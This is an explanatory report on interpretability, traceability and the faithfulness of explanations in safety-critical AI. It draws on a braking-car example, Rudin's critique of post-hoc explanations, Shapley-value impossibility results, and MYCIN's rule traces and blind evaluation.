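# Interpretability, traceability and explainability in safety-critical AI: what can be traced and whether explanations are faithful

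## What interpretable, traceable, explainable and faithful mean

Interpretability, traceability and explainability are properties that engineers, regulators and vendors want artificial intelligence (AI) to have in safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Examples include emergency braking in cars, landing aids for aircraft and software that reads medical scans. Demand for these properties has grown with machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than written rules. Engineers can read conventional code line by line, but they learn very little from reading a trained model that way, and someone still has to decide whether the model may control a car's brakes.

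In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes four groups who need explanations for different reasons: developers, certifying authorities, the crews and controllers who work with a system, and the maintenance staff and accident investigators who must find out afterwards what it did. A pilot needs a short, timely explanation, while an investigator wants the detail. EASA also observes that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants back to knowledge-based systems, which use a separate reasoning engine to draw conclusions from explicitly written facts and rules. People often describe these systems as interpretable, traceable and explainable, but the three words mean different things, and none of them guarantees that an explanation is true.

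### Faithful and plausible explanations

In a hypothetical case, a car with automatic emergency braking brakes hard on a street. The event log shows the message "braked for pedestrian" beside a camera image with a red outline around a person stepping off the kerb. The engineer reviewing the event finds nothing odd, since there was a person and braking was right. Later, when a colleague edits a dark shadow on the road out of the image, leaves the person where they were and runs the system again, it does not brake.

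The message in the log is a plausible explanation, because people find it convincing, but it is not a faithful one, because it does not reflect what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers who blur these two qualities put users at risk. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the program reasoned. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. Similarly, the braking engineer who believes the log message closes the file as a correct detection, and the fleet keeps driving with a system that may brake for shadows on an empty road or miss a pedestrian under cloud.

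An intervention exposed the message. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, a reasoning step or an internal value, made to see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common form called erasure. The tester deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as most important and expects the decision to change, or deletes the least important parts and expects it to stay the same. If the car braked for the pedestrian, removing the shadow should have made no difference.

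One edit doesn't show whether the message is false or only incomplete, which is a lesser fault. It would be incomplete if the system needed both the shadow and the person, perhaps because the shadow made the person's legs stand out against the road. Erasing the person and keeping the shadow would settle the question, because if the car still brakes, the person made no difference in that scene. Erasure also needs care in cases like this, because its use on input scores assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg expressly decline to endorse that assumption.

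Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when the tool highlighted meaningful words, and they would do better at their task, even though every highlight misstated what the classifier had relied on.

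They also found two other assumptions behind tests in the literature. One is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This is doubtful, since two programs can compute the same function by different steps. The other is that similar inputs with similar decisions should receive similar explanations. A single counterexample is enough for tests of this kind to show a failure, but proving faithfulness would require an enormous number of inputs.

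An explanation is also shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out and will not match the computation for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. The braking message might be reliable at night and wrong in low sun. A safety engineer could still use it if someone had measured the conditions in which it is reliable.

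### Five words for the system

Faithfulness is a property of an explanation. Other terms describe the system or its decisions, and people often use them interchangeably. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, distinguishes five of them.

A system is interpretable, in their usage, if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand its output and the causal process that produced it from the input. One example is a rule that brakes a car whenever an obstacle is closer than eight metres and the car is moving faster than walking pace. Interpretability is built into a system, and Cynthia Rudin and others prefer such models to explanations added afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be verified. They cite attention,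 a mechanism in language models that researchers had taken as a readable record of what a model relied on, until later work cast doubt on that.

A system is explainable if it outputs an explanation in addition to its decision. Kuznietsov and colleagues add that this explanation may not reflect the causal chain that produced the decision. The braking system is therefore explainable, even though the clear message it gave was wrong.

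Justifiability is whether one can explain why an output was good, by somebody's definition of good, without necessarily explaining how the system computed it. Stopping for a person who steps off the kerb is easy to justify. The log entry "Braked for pedestrian" is therefore a fair justification even though it is a bad account of the cause, and an engineer reading the log cannot tell which of the two it is meant to be. Transparency is broader still. Kuznietsov and colleagues use the term for the result of many measures around a system, including documentation, standards and risk assessments.

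Traceability is the most demanding of the five. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system traceable only if an outsider, such as an auditor, can "follow the causal chain" behind a decision from input to output. Any black box, a component whose workings people cannot understand, breaks the chain. A system made entirely of readable parts can also be too large to trace. Suppose a rule base holds 50,000 short rules, each understandable by itself. One decision may use thousands of them, with the conclusions of early rules triggering later ones. Predicting what the whole rule base will do is even harder, because thirty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion different situations.

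To follow a causal chain, a person has to know what its steps represent. An auditor could print every multiplication that the braking software performed on the camera image, check each result, and still not know why the car stopped. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for auditors from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, likewise notes that people can understand a black box's computations in purely algorithmic terms while the meaning of those computations in human concepts stays unclear.

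### Two senses of traceability

Software engineers mostly call a system traceable when its documents link each requirement to the design that meets it and the test that checks it. Stoppa (2025), in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*, describes commercial tools that provide "end-to-end traceability from initial specifications to the verified, tested implementation". Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls for comparable links for machine learning, from the conditions in which an aircraft system must work down to the neural networks inside it.

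The policy literature also tends to define traceability in terms of data. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, take it to mean that data sets and processes should be "documented as thoroughly as possible". EASA's glossary defines the traceability of data as the ability to "track the journey of a data input" through sampling, labelling, processing and decision-making, so the auditor tracks the data even at the decision stage.

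The maker of the braking system could satisfy all of this by keeping the camera frame, the software version, the training images, the test reports and the signature of the person who approved the release. An investigator could then replay the event exactly, and would find the false message among the records. The colleague who erased the shadow also relied on these records, and needed the saved frame to edit and the software version to rerun. Records do not show why a system acted as it did, but they let someone test an explanation later, which is one purpose of legal duties to keep logs.

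Language model researchers use "traceability" in their own sense. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability "to link underlying source data to generated outputs", that is, to connect what a model writes with the texts it learned from. This requires knowing how training on those texts affected the output, which a list of the texts alone cannot show. This report calls it "tracing to training data".

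### Inconsistent usage, and the usage from here on

Researchers also disagree about the other terms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use them interchangeably, and that the choice often follows the intuitions of their discipline. EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results. The braking system fails by that standard because its message was not reliable, although it passes Kuznietsov and colleagues' test. Poretschkin and colleagues treat transparency and traceability as one characteristic, which a system has when its decisions "can be fully or partially understood by a human". They use explainability only for single predictions and interpretability only for the model as a whole. Hohensinner and colleagues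 call interpretability a "passive property" of a model and explainability a matter of "active processes".

Practitioners don't agree on the terms either. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of 15 participants regarded explainability and interpretability as interchangeable. In a survey for *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the field, researchers named 40 different methods in six classes of explanation across just 34 responses. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), this confusion causes practical problems when people document validation evidence, compare methods or are asked by a regulator what a claim about a model means. Official wording may also change. EASA has since released a further issue of its concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to symbolic AI, including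 knowledge-based systems.

From here on, an interpretable system is one simple enough for a competent person to follow how it gets from input to output. An explainable system also outputs a reason for its decision, which may or may not be the real one. "Traceability of the computation" means an outside auditor can follow the full causal chain. "Traceability of records" means someone can reconstruct what happened from documents on data, versions, requirements, inputs and actions. "Faithful" and "plausible" mean what they did in the braking case.

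### The systems

A neural network is a large formula that turns numbers into other numbers. In the braking system, the inputs are the brightness values of the camera's pixels and the output is a score for "brake", with layers of small units in between. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ … xₙ by weights w₁ … wₙ, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum, which gives a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). These results are called activations, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The weights come from training. As Poretschkin and colleagues describe it, training usually starts from random weights, runs examples through the network, measures how far the results are from the correct answers and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, many times over. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations differ for every image. If most pedestrians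 in the training photographs cast shadows, weights that respond to shadows can shrink the gap about as well as weights that respond to people.

Explanations for such networks are often post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the network has made its decision. One popular method, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. When the input is an image, the scores can be laid over it as a heat map. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution against assuming that the features scored as important caused the prediction, because people can often change the explanation without changing the prediction.

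A knowledge-based system works from statements that a person can read. Its facts might include "there is a pedestrian in the lane" and "impact in 1.2 seconds", and one of its rules might be "if there is a pedestrian in the lane and impact is less than two seconds away, brake". The reasoning engine matches rules to facts, adds the conclusions as new facts and repeats. It can list the rules it applied, as could the expert systems that were among AI's first successful applications. If a neural network reads the camera image and reports the pedestrian, the combination is a neuro-symbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit rules or logic. Its rule trace would correctly show "pedestrian in the lane, therefore brake", but it would not show whether a shadow had led the network to report a pedestrian.

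A language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It produces an answer piece by piece, adding each new piece to the input for the next. It stores what it learned as numbers called weights. Hohensinner and colleagues give 117 million weights for OpenAI's first GPT model (2018) and one trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025). By default, the weights do not link back to the training texts.

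A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model generates before or with its answer. The model generates each word from the text so far, so an earlier sentence can influence the answer, but activations that never appear as words may already have determined it. The text resembles a person's written working, which makes it highly plausible whether or not it is faithful. Its faithfulness can be tested as with the street image, by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

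The table applies the terms to four typical systems. It leaves out justifiability, which depends on the particular decision and on what someone counts as a good outcome.

| System | Interpretable | Explainable | Traceability of the computation | Traceability of records | Explanation faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | Yes | Yes, the path through the tree | Yes | Needs the inputs and the tree | Yes, the path is the computation |
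| Very large rule base | Each rule, but not the whole | Yes, a list of the rules it applied | Possible in principle, often lost through size | Needs the facts and the exact version of the rules | Yes for the full list; a summary needs testing |
| Image classifier with heat map | No | Yes, the heat map | No | Needs the image, the weights and the training data | Unknown without interventions |
| Language model with written reasoning | No | Yes, the chain of thought | No | Needs the full input, the settings and the exact model version | Unknown without interventions |

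## What theory says an explanation can guarantee

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation of a black box can never be fully right.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin observes that most explanations of a black box are second, simpler models that reproduce most of its outputs. If the second model agreed with the original on every input, the owners could deploy the readable model instead. As long as they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere, which is why Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one decision in ten, and a user looking at a single decision cannot tell whether it is one of those.

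An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, included race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely match the predictions of one that does not. ProPublica's model therefore could not show whether COMPAS depends on race.

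Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models when the data are tables with meaningful columns. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that some field may need a black box, though she had not come across one.

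Theorists have since formalized parts of this argument. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single explanation that simplifies a model can stay faithful under every distribution of inputs. Suppose a simplified explanation of the braking network is right except in low sun, which makes up 2% of the test images, so it agrees with the network on 98% of them. In a country where 30% of winter driving is in low sun, agreement in winter would fall to 70%, even though the network is unchanged.

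Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex task, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[length of explanation] ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

Here Q(Y|X) is the probability the AI assigns to the correct output Y for input X, so −log Q is small when the AI is good. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can recompute the AI's probabilities, and then needs only about −log Q more symbols to pick out the correct output. Together, the explanation and those symbols amount to a program that produces Y from X, so their combined length must be at least C(Y|X). The explanation therefore has to be long if the task is complex and the AI is good.

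This applies mainly to systems that write text or generate images. A decision to brake is a single yes or no, which never needs a long program, so the inequality rules out no explanation of it unless the explanation must also cover the network's internal values. Nobody can compute C(Y|X) for a realistic task. Unlike Rudin, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining only the parts of the behaviour that matter.

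### Replies to Rudin

That advice points to a weakness in Rudin's argument, which depends on treating an explanation as a copy of the model. The question "Would the car have braked without the shadow?" can be answered correctly in one sentence, without copying the model. Rudin does consider explanations of this type, such as telling an applicant that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. She objects that the smallest change needed may differ from person to person, and that such an explanation does not help a judge or doctor weigh facts the model never received. The explanation can still be true even if these objections limit its usefulness.

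Another reply is that some tasks have no interpretable model that is good enough. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) agree with much of Rudin's case in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, and they built an interpretable detector for overshooting tops, a cloud feature associated with severe weather. They reduced satellite images to a few measurements, such as cloud texture. Their model adds up one curve for each measurement and terms for some pairs of measurements, so a meteorologist can plot every curve and correct it by hand. It is less accurate than more complex models. The developers regard this as a trade-off between average accuracy and the risk of catastrophic errors, and they hold that some tasks are too complex for any interpretable model. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), who aim to replace black boxes, also write in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for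 Mining Interpretable Models* that people still often face this trade-off.

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, which camera images lack. Her mandate would apply at once to the part of the braking system that turns "pedestrian in the lane" into a command to brake, since a readable rule can do that job. It would have no effect on the part that finds pedestrians in the image until somebody built an interpretable detector that worked equally well.

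### Shapley values

If an explanation only has to answer a specific question, its user needs to know which question it answers. Many feature attributions rest on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For n input features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The function v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary over a reference set of inputs, called the baseline. This amounts to revealing the features in random order and recording how much the average output changes when feature i is revealed.

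Two cars might each have two obstacle sensors, a and b, that both read 1. The first car brakes if a AND b read 1, and the second brakes if a OR b reads 1. An output of 1 means "brake". Under a uniform baseline, an unknown sensor is equally likely to read 0 or 1.

| Known readings | Average output, AND | Average output, OR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| a = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
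| a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND car, revealing sensor a first raises the average by 0.25, and revealing it second raises it by 0.5. Its score is the mean of these rises, 0.375, and b has the same score. In the OR car, the rises are 0.25 and 0, so each sensor scores 0.125. The two sensors therefore have equal shares in both cars. But if one sensor fails and reads 0, the OR car still brakes and the AND car doesn't, which is probably what a safety engineer most wants to know.

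An engineer who knew the car followed one of these two rules could tell which one from the absolute size of the scores. This method fails when the set of possible models is larger.

### Explanations that come with a guarantee

An abductive explanation is a set of input facts that guarantees the output and from which no fact can be dropped without losing that guarantee. In symbols, for a model κ with input v and output c, it is an irreducible set S such that every input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S also has κ(x) = c. In the AND car, the only such set is {a = 1, b = 1}. The OR car has two, {a = 1} and {b = 1}, because either sensor is enough. A contrastive explanation is an irreducible set of inputs whose change can alter the output. In the AND car, changing one sensor can do this, while in the OR car both must change.

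*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses abductive explanations to check Shapley scores. It defines a feature as relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. One would expect irrelevant features to have scores of zero and relevant features to have nonzero scores.

Their three-input example is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), which can describe a car that uses its camera (x₂) in daylight (x₁ = 1) and its radar (x₃) at night to decide whether to brake. Suppose that in daylight the camera shows a clear road, the radar shows an obstacle, and the car does not brake. Daylight and the camera reading guarantee this outcome whatever the radar shows, so the radar is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. Applying the same formula to the other inputs gives −1/4 for daylight and −3/8 for the camera. The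 program ignored the radar, which is the design flaw an investigator would be looking for. From these values, however, the investigator would naturally conclude that the radar reading had counted towards braking and the camera had outweighed it.

The opposite error happens when all three inputs are 1 and the car brakes. Daylight then scores exactly 0, although it belongs to one of the two abductive explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva used a computer to search functions of three and four inputs and found cases with both errors, where a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends this to functions with arbitrarily many inputs, where irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones.

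The radar's score of 1/8 averages over days and nights, and at night the radar decides, so the score is a reasonable summary of a car that drives at all hours. But it is a poor explanation of why the car failed to brake that afternoon. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that repairing such scores adds complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning.

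### Two impossibility theorems

The trouble extends beyond Shapley values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider any scoring method with two properties. It is complete if the scores for an input x add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline μ:

Σⱼ Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

A scoring method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Both SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley scores, and the Integrated Gradients method have these properties.

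The problem arises even with a single input. Suppose a sensor reading s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and compare the models f(s) = |2s − 1| and g(s) = 1 − |2s − 1|. Both output 0.5 at s = 0.75 and average 0.5 over the whole range, so completeness requires a score of 0 for both. But a slightly higher reading raises the output of f and lowers that of g. A model that always outputs 0.5 also scores 0. Because the score depends on the model's outputs across the whole range, the engineer cannot use it to determine how the output changes near 0.75.

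In the theorem, a user looks at the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows when feature j changes by up to δ. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, sensitivity that of correctly switching to the second, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method and every way of reading its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

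A coin toss already achieves equality in the bound. The bound holds when the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the interval under study and the class of possible models is rich enough to join the local behaviour to a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second condition.

People do interpret scores in the way the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

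A method could fail on the least favourable model while working well on most others, so Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a result about averages. For models of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, at one chosen input and for suitable baselines, the sign of the score does not match the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time.

If the model is linear, the scores do reveal its behaviour. For any model, the slope at x shows how the output responds to small enough changes. For larger changes, one can query the model repeatedly. With n random queries of one feature, a simple test raises no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the range tested and L limits how fast the output can change. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, about 20,000 runs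 would detect over 90% of real effects of the chosen size. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could test every combination of pixels in a camera frame this way.

Retraining a model also limits what an explanation can guarantee. Safety engineers often fit two sensors that measure the same thing, so their readings are strongly correlated, or collinear. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features by importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on radar, and another produces one that relies more on laser ranging. A complete ranking has to put one sensor first, say radar. Stability then requires radar to come first for the second model too, but faithfulness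 to that model requires laser ranging to come first. The proof assumes only that both kinds of run occur, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

They recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. The average describes what training tends to produce, but after a crash the investigator needs the scores of the one model that was in the car. Those scores can be faithful and complete, but the next software update may reverse them.

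### The cost of an exact answer

Guaranteed explanations avoid these errors but are difficult to compute. One can find an abductive explanation by starting with all the input facts and releasing them one at a time. A fact stays released if the remaining facts still guarantee the output. Each step requires checking that the output stays the same for all possible values of the released inputs, and the amount of computation this takes depends on the type of model.

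Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard several such questions are to answer for models with yes-or-no inputs. "Polynomial" in the table means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No known method solves the NP-complete or coNP-complete problems this fast in every case, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and they expect #P-complete problems, which involve counting, to be at least as hard.

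| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs alter the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do k facts or fewer guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

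The table supports the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, though the last row is a tie. It does not rank trees against linear models. Finding the shortest guarantee is hard even for a decision tree. Anyone can read the tree's path to a decision, but the path lists every test along the way, including tests that made no difference. For example, if a tree first tests for rain and then applies the same braking rule on both branches, the path includes "no rain" even though rain does not affect the decision.

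Barceló and colleagues do not claim that interpretability should be defined by the amount of computation needed to explain a model. Their results concern the worst case in each class of models, so a particular network may be quick to explain.

Explanations with strict guarantees can also grow too large to be informative, a common criticism according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). For a camera image, the guarantee has to hold for every setting of the pixels outside the explanation, including pictures that no camera would take, so the explanation may need nearly all the pixels. Researchers therefore relaxed the guarantee to require only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ, say 95%.

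This makes the explanations shorter but can make them harder to find. In the OR car, suppose a reads 1 and b reads 0. With neither reading known, the car brakes in 75% of cases. Knowing only b lowers that to 50%, and knowing a raises it to 100%. Because an extra fact can lower the probability, releasing facts one at a time no longer works reliably. Finding an irreducible explanation of this relaxed type for a single decision is NP-hard even for decision trees, where finding one of the strict type takes polynomial time.

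The global version is to find which inputs settle the decision on average over a data set. Bassan and colleagues show that this is easier, because an algorithm can find an irreducible set of such inputs in polynomial time, even for a neural network. An auditor reviewing a fleet's overall behaviour may therefore get a guaranteed answer more quickly than an investigator with a single image from before a crash.

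Designers can also choose models that make exact answers easier to compute. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), explaining models that combine decision trees becomes tractable when the number of trees is small and fixed, at least for irreducible guarantees. Finding the shortest guarantee remains NP-hard, and combinations of linear models remain harder to explain.

### From the theorem to the car

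Each of these proofs relies on a simplified description of a model, which may not fit the real one. Caraker and colleagues derived a formula for how strongly gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees one after another, favours one of two correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.26, but in their runs the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The computer-checked algebra is correct, but it assumes an idealised account of how the trees split the data, and Caraker and colleagues treat such figures as order-of-magnitude predictions. Their impossibility theorem does not depend on the formula.

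Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues could not rule out by proof that ordinary training produces networks whose scores happen to be informative, so they tested this by training networks on eight data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of those experiments.

A proof about one particular model also covers only the function from the model's inputs to its outputs. "Daylight and a clear camera guarantee no braking" remains true of that function even if the daylight sensor was stuck, the camera lens was dirty, or the workshop had installed a different software version, and in each case it may mislead whoever investigates the crash. Such a proof also does not show how the output was computed, because two programs that compute the same function by different steps have exactly the same abductive explanations.

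## Knowledge-based systems in practice and what their traces show

Knowledge-based systems can record the steps by which they reached an output, which those proofs leave out. Supporters consider this a strong reason to use them where errors are dangerous. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) sets out the usual case. Each symbol in such a system stands for one clearly defined thing, and the language that combines the symbols has a formally defined meaning, so people can generally explain both the symbols and the conclusions. Because the knowledge is separate from the inference engine, developers can also reuse the engine in another field. As long as the engine takes no heuristic shortcuts, the same input generally gives the same output.

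*Narrative Review on Symbolic Approaches for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that these systems reason by formal inference, in steps that people can trace. It considers them ideal for fields such as medicine and law, but also describes them as rigid, costly to build and hard to scale. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, also say that people could follow the chains of inference in early rule-based programs, but call the programs brittle in complex, noisy environments. Both works cite MYCIN as an example, and its developers published enough detail to check the claim of traceability step by step.

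### How MYCIN explained its questions

MYCIN was a Stanford University program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and about 500 later. The engine applied them by backward chaining, starting from a question it had to settle and looking for rules that could settle it. If a rule depended on something unknown, finding that out became a new goal. This continued until the engine had what it needed or had to ask the doctor.

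*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation in which the goal is to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood. Rule 003 can do this, but it needs the bacterium's broader category, so finding the category becomes the next goal. Rule 037 gives strong evidence for one category, the enterobacteria, if the bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and can live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital. MYCIN has already established the first three conditions. It has no rule that could establish where the patient caught the infection, so it prompts the doctor for that information.

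Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. MYCIN then prints that the answer will help determine the category. Next it prints rule 037, listing the conditions already established separately from the one still open. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves one step up the chain and prints rule 003. HOW moves down the chain. If the doctor asks HOW about the oxygen condition, MYCIN names rule 027, and for the staining result it refers to the doctor's answer to question 11.

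These replies are faithful to the run because the program builds them from its rules and a record of the consultation. The record is a tree of goals that lists, under each goal, the rules the engine tried, whether each succeeded and, if not, why it failed. A doctor can therefore also ask why MYCIN ruled an organism out. The developers wrote every rule from 60 building blocks that have English templates, so the printed rule is a translation of the rule the engine ran, and editing the rule also changes its explanation. However, the developers hand-coded the explanation routines' information about the engine itself, so a later change to the engine alone could have made that part of an explanation wrong.

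An auditor can follow the whole chain back to what the doctor typed. As with the braking car's sensors, someone still has to check separately whether those inputs were right.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

Most of MYCIN's rules give evidence for a conclusion without proving it. The doctors who supplied them said that a finding "suggests" a diagnosis, so each conclusion carries a certainty factor between −1 and +1. The engine multiplies this factor by the certainty of the rule's conditions. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, it combines them as

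X + Y(1 − X)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, in either order. The trace also shows this arithmetic. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the doctor had entered E. coli as a possibility with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. An auditor can work out from the last two totals that the final rule, rule 003, contributed a factor of about 0.42.

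*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, is frank about the weaknesses of this scheme. In an early version, the engine added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so one rule could cancel any number of others, and this occasionally led to incorrect conclusions. The developers changed the formula for conflicting evidence to

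(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

which leaves about 0.99 in the same case. A trace of the early version would have shown correct arithmetic throughout.

The factors also mix judgements of likelihood and danger. For a patient with burns, one rule recommends treating for the bacterium Pseudomonas and leaves out several others that could also be responsible. Its factor is high partly because Pseudomonas is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Someone reading the trace cannot tell how much each judgement contributed to the number.

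The result also depends on how the rule author divides knowledge into rules. Suppose each of three findings, A, B and C, supports a diagnosis with a factor of 0.5, and a patient has all three. A single rule with the condition "A or B or C" gives 0.5, while three separate rules give 0.875. Weak evidence also adds up quickly, as ten rules with a factor of 0.1 each give 0.65 together.

This led to an argument among the developers in 1976. Victor Yu, a doctor who was writing the meningitis rules, used factors as small as 0.05 and relied on the engine to combine them. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that a doctor might think the combined findings made no sense and ask, for instance, why the patient had received steroids at all. Yu replied that the findings were independent. He had also said that writing out the combinations would take far more rules and that he could not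 be sure of covering every case. So although a doctor could read each of his rules, nobody had read all the combinations in which they might apply.

### The blind evaluation

MYCIN's advice nevertheless compared well with that of specialists. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the system on ten difficult meningitis cases chosen by a physician unfamiliar with its methods. Five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them all without knowing who had written each one or that one prescriber was a computer program.

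| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases with a majority of "acceptable" ratings | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treating doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Faculty, mean of five | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 2 among all five |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

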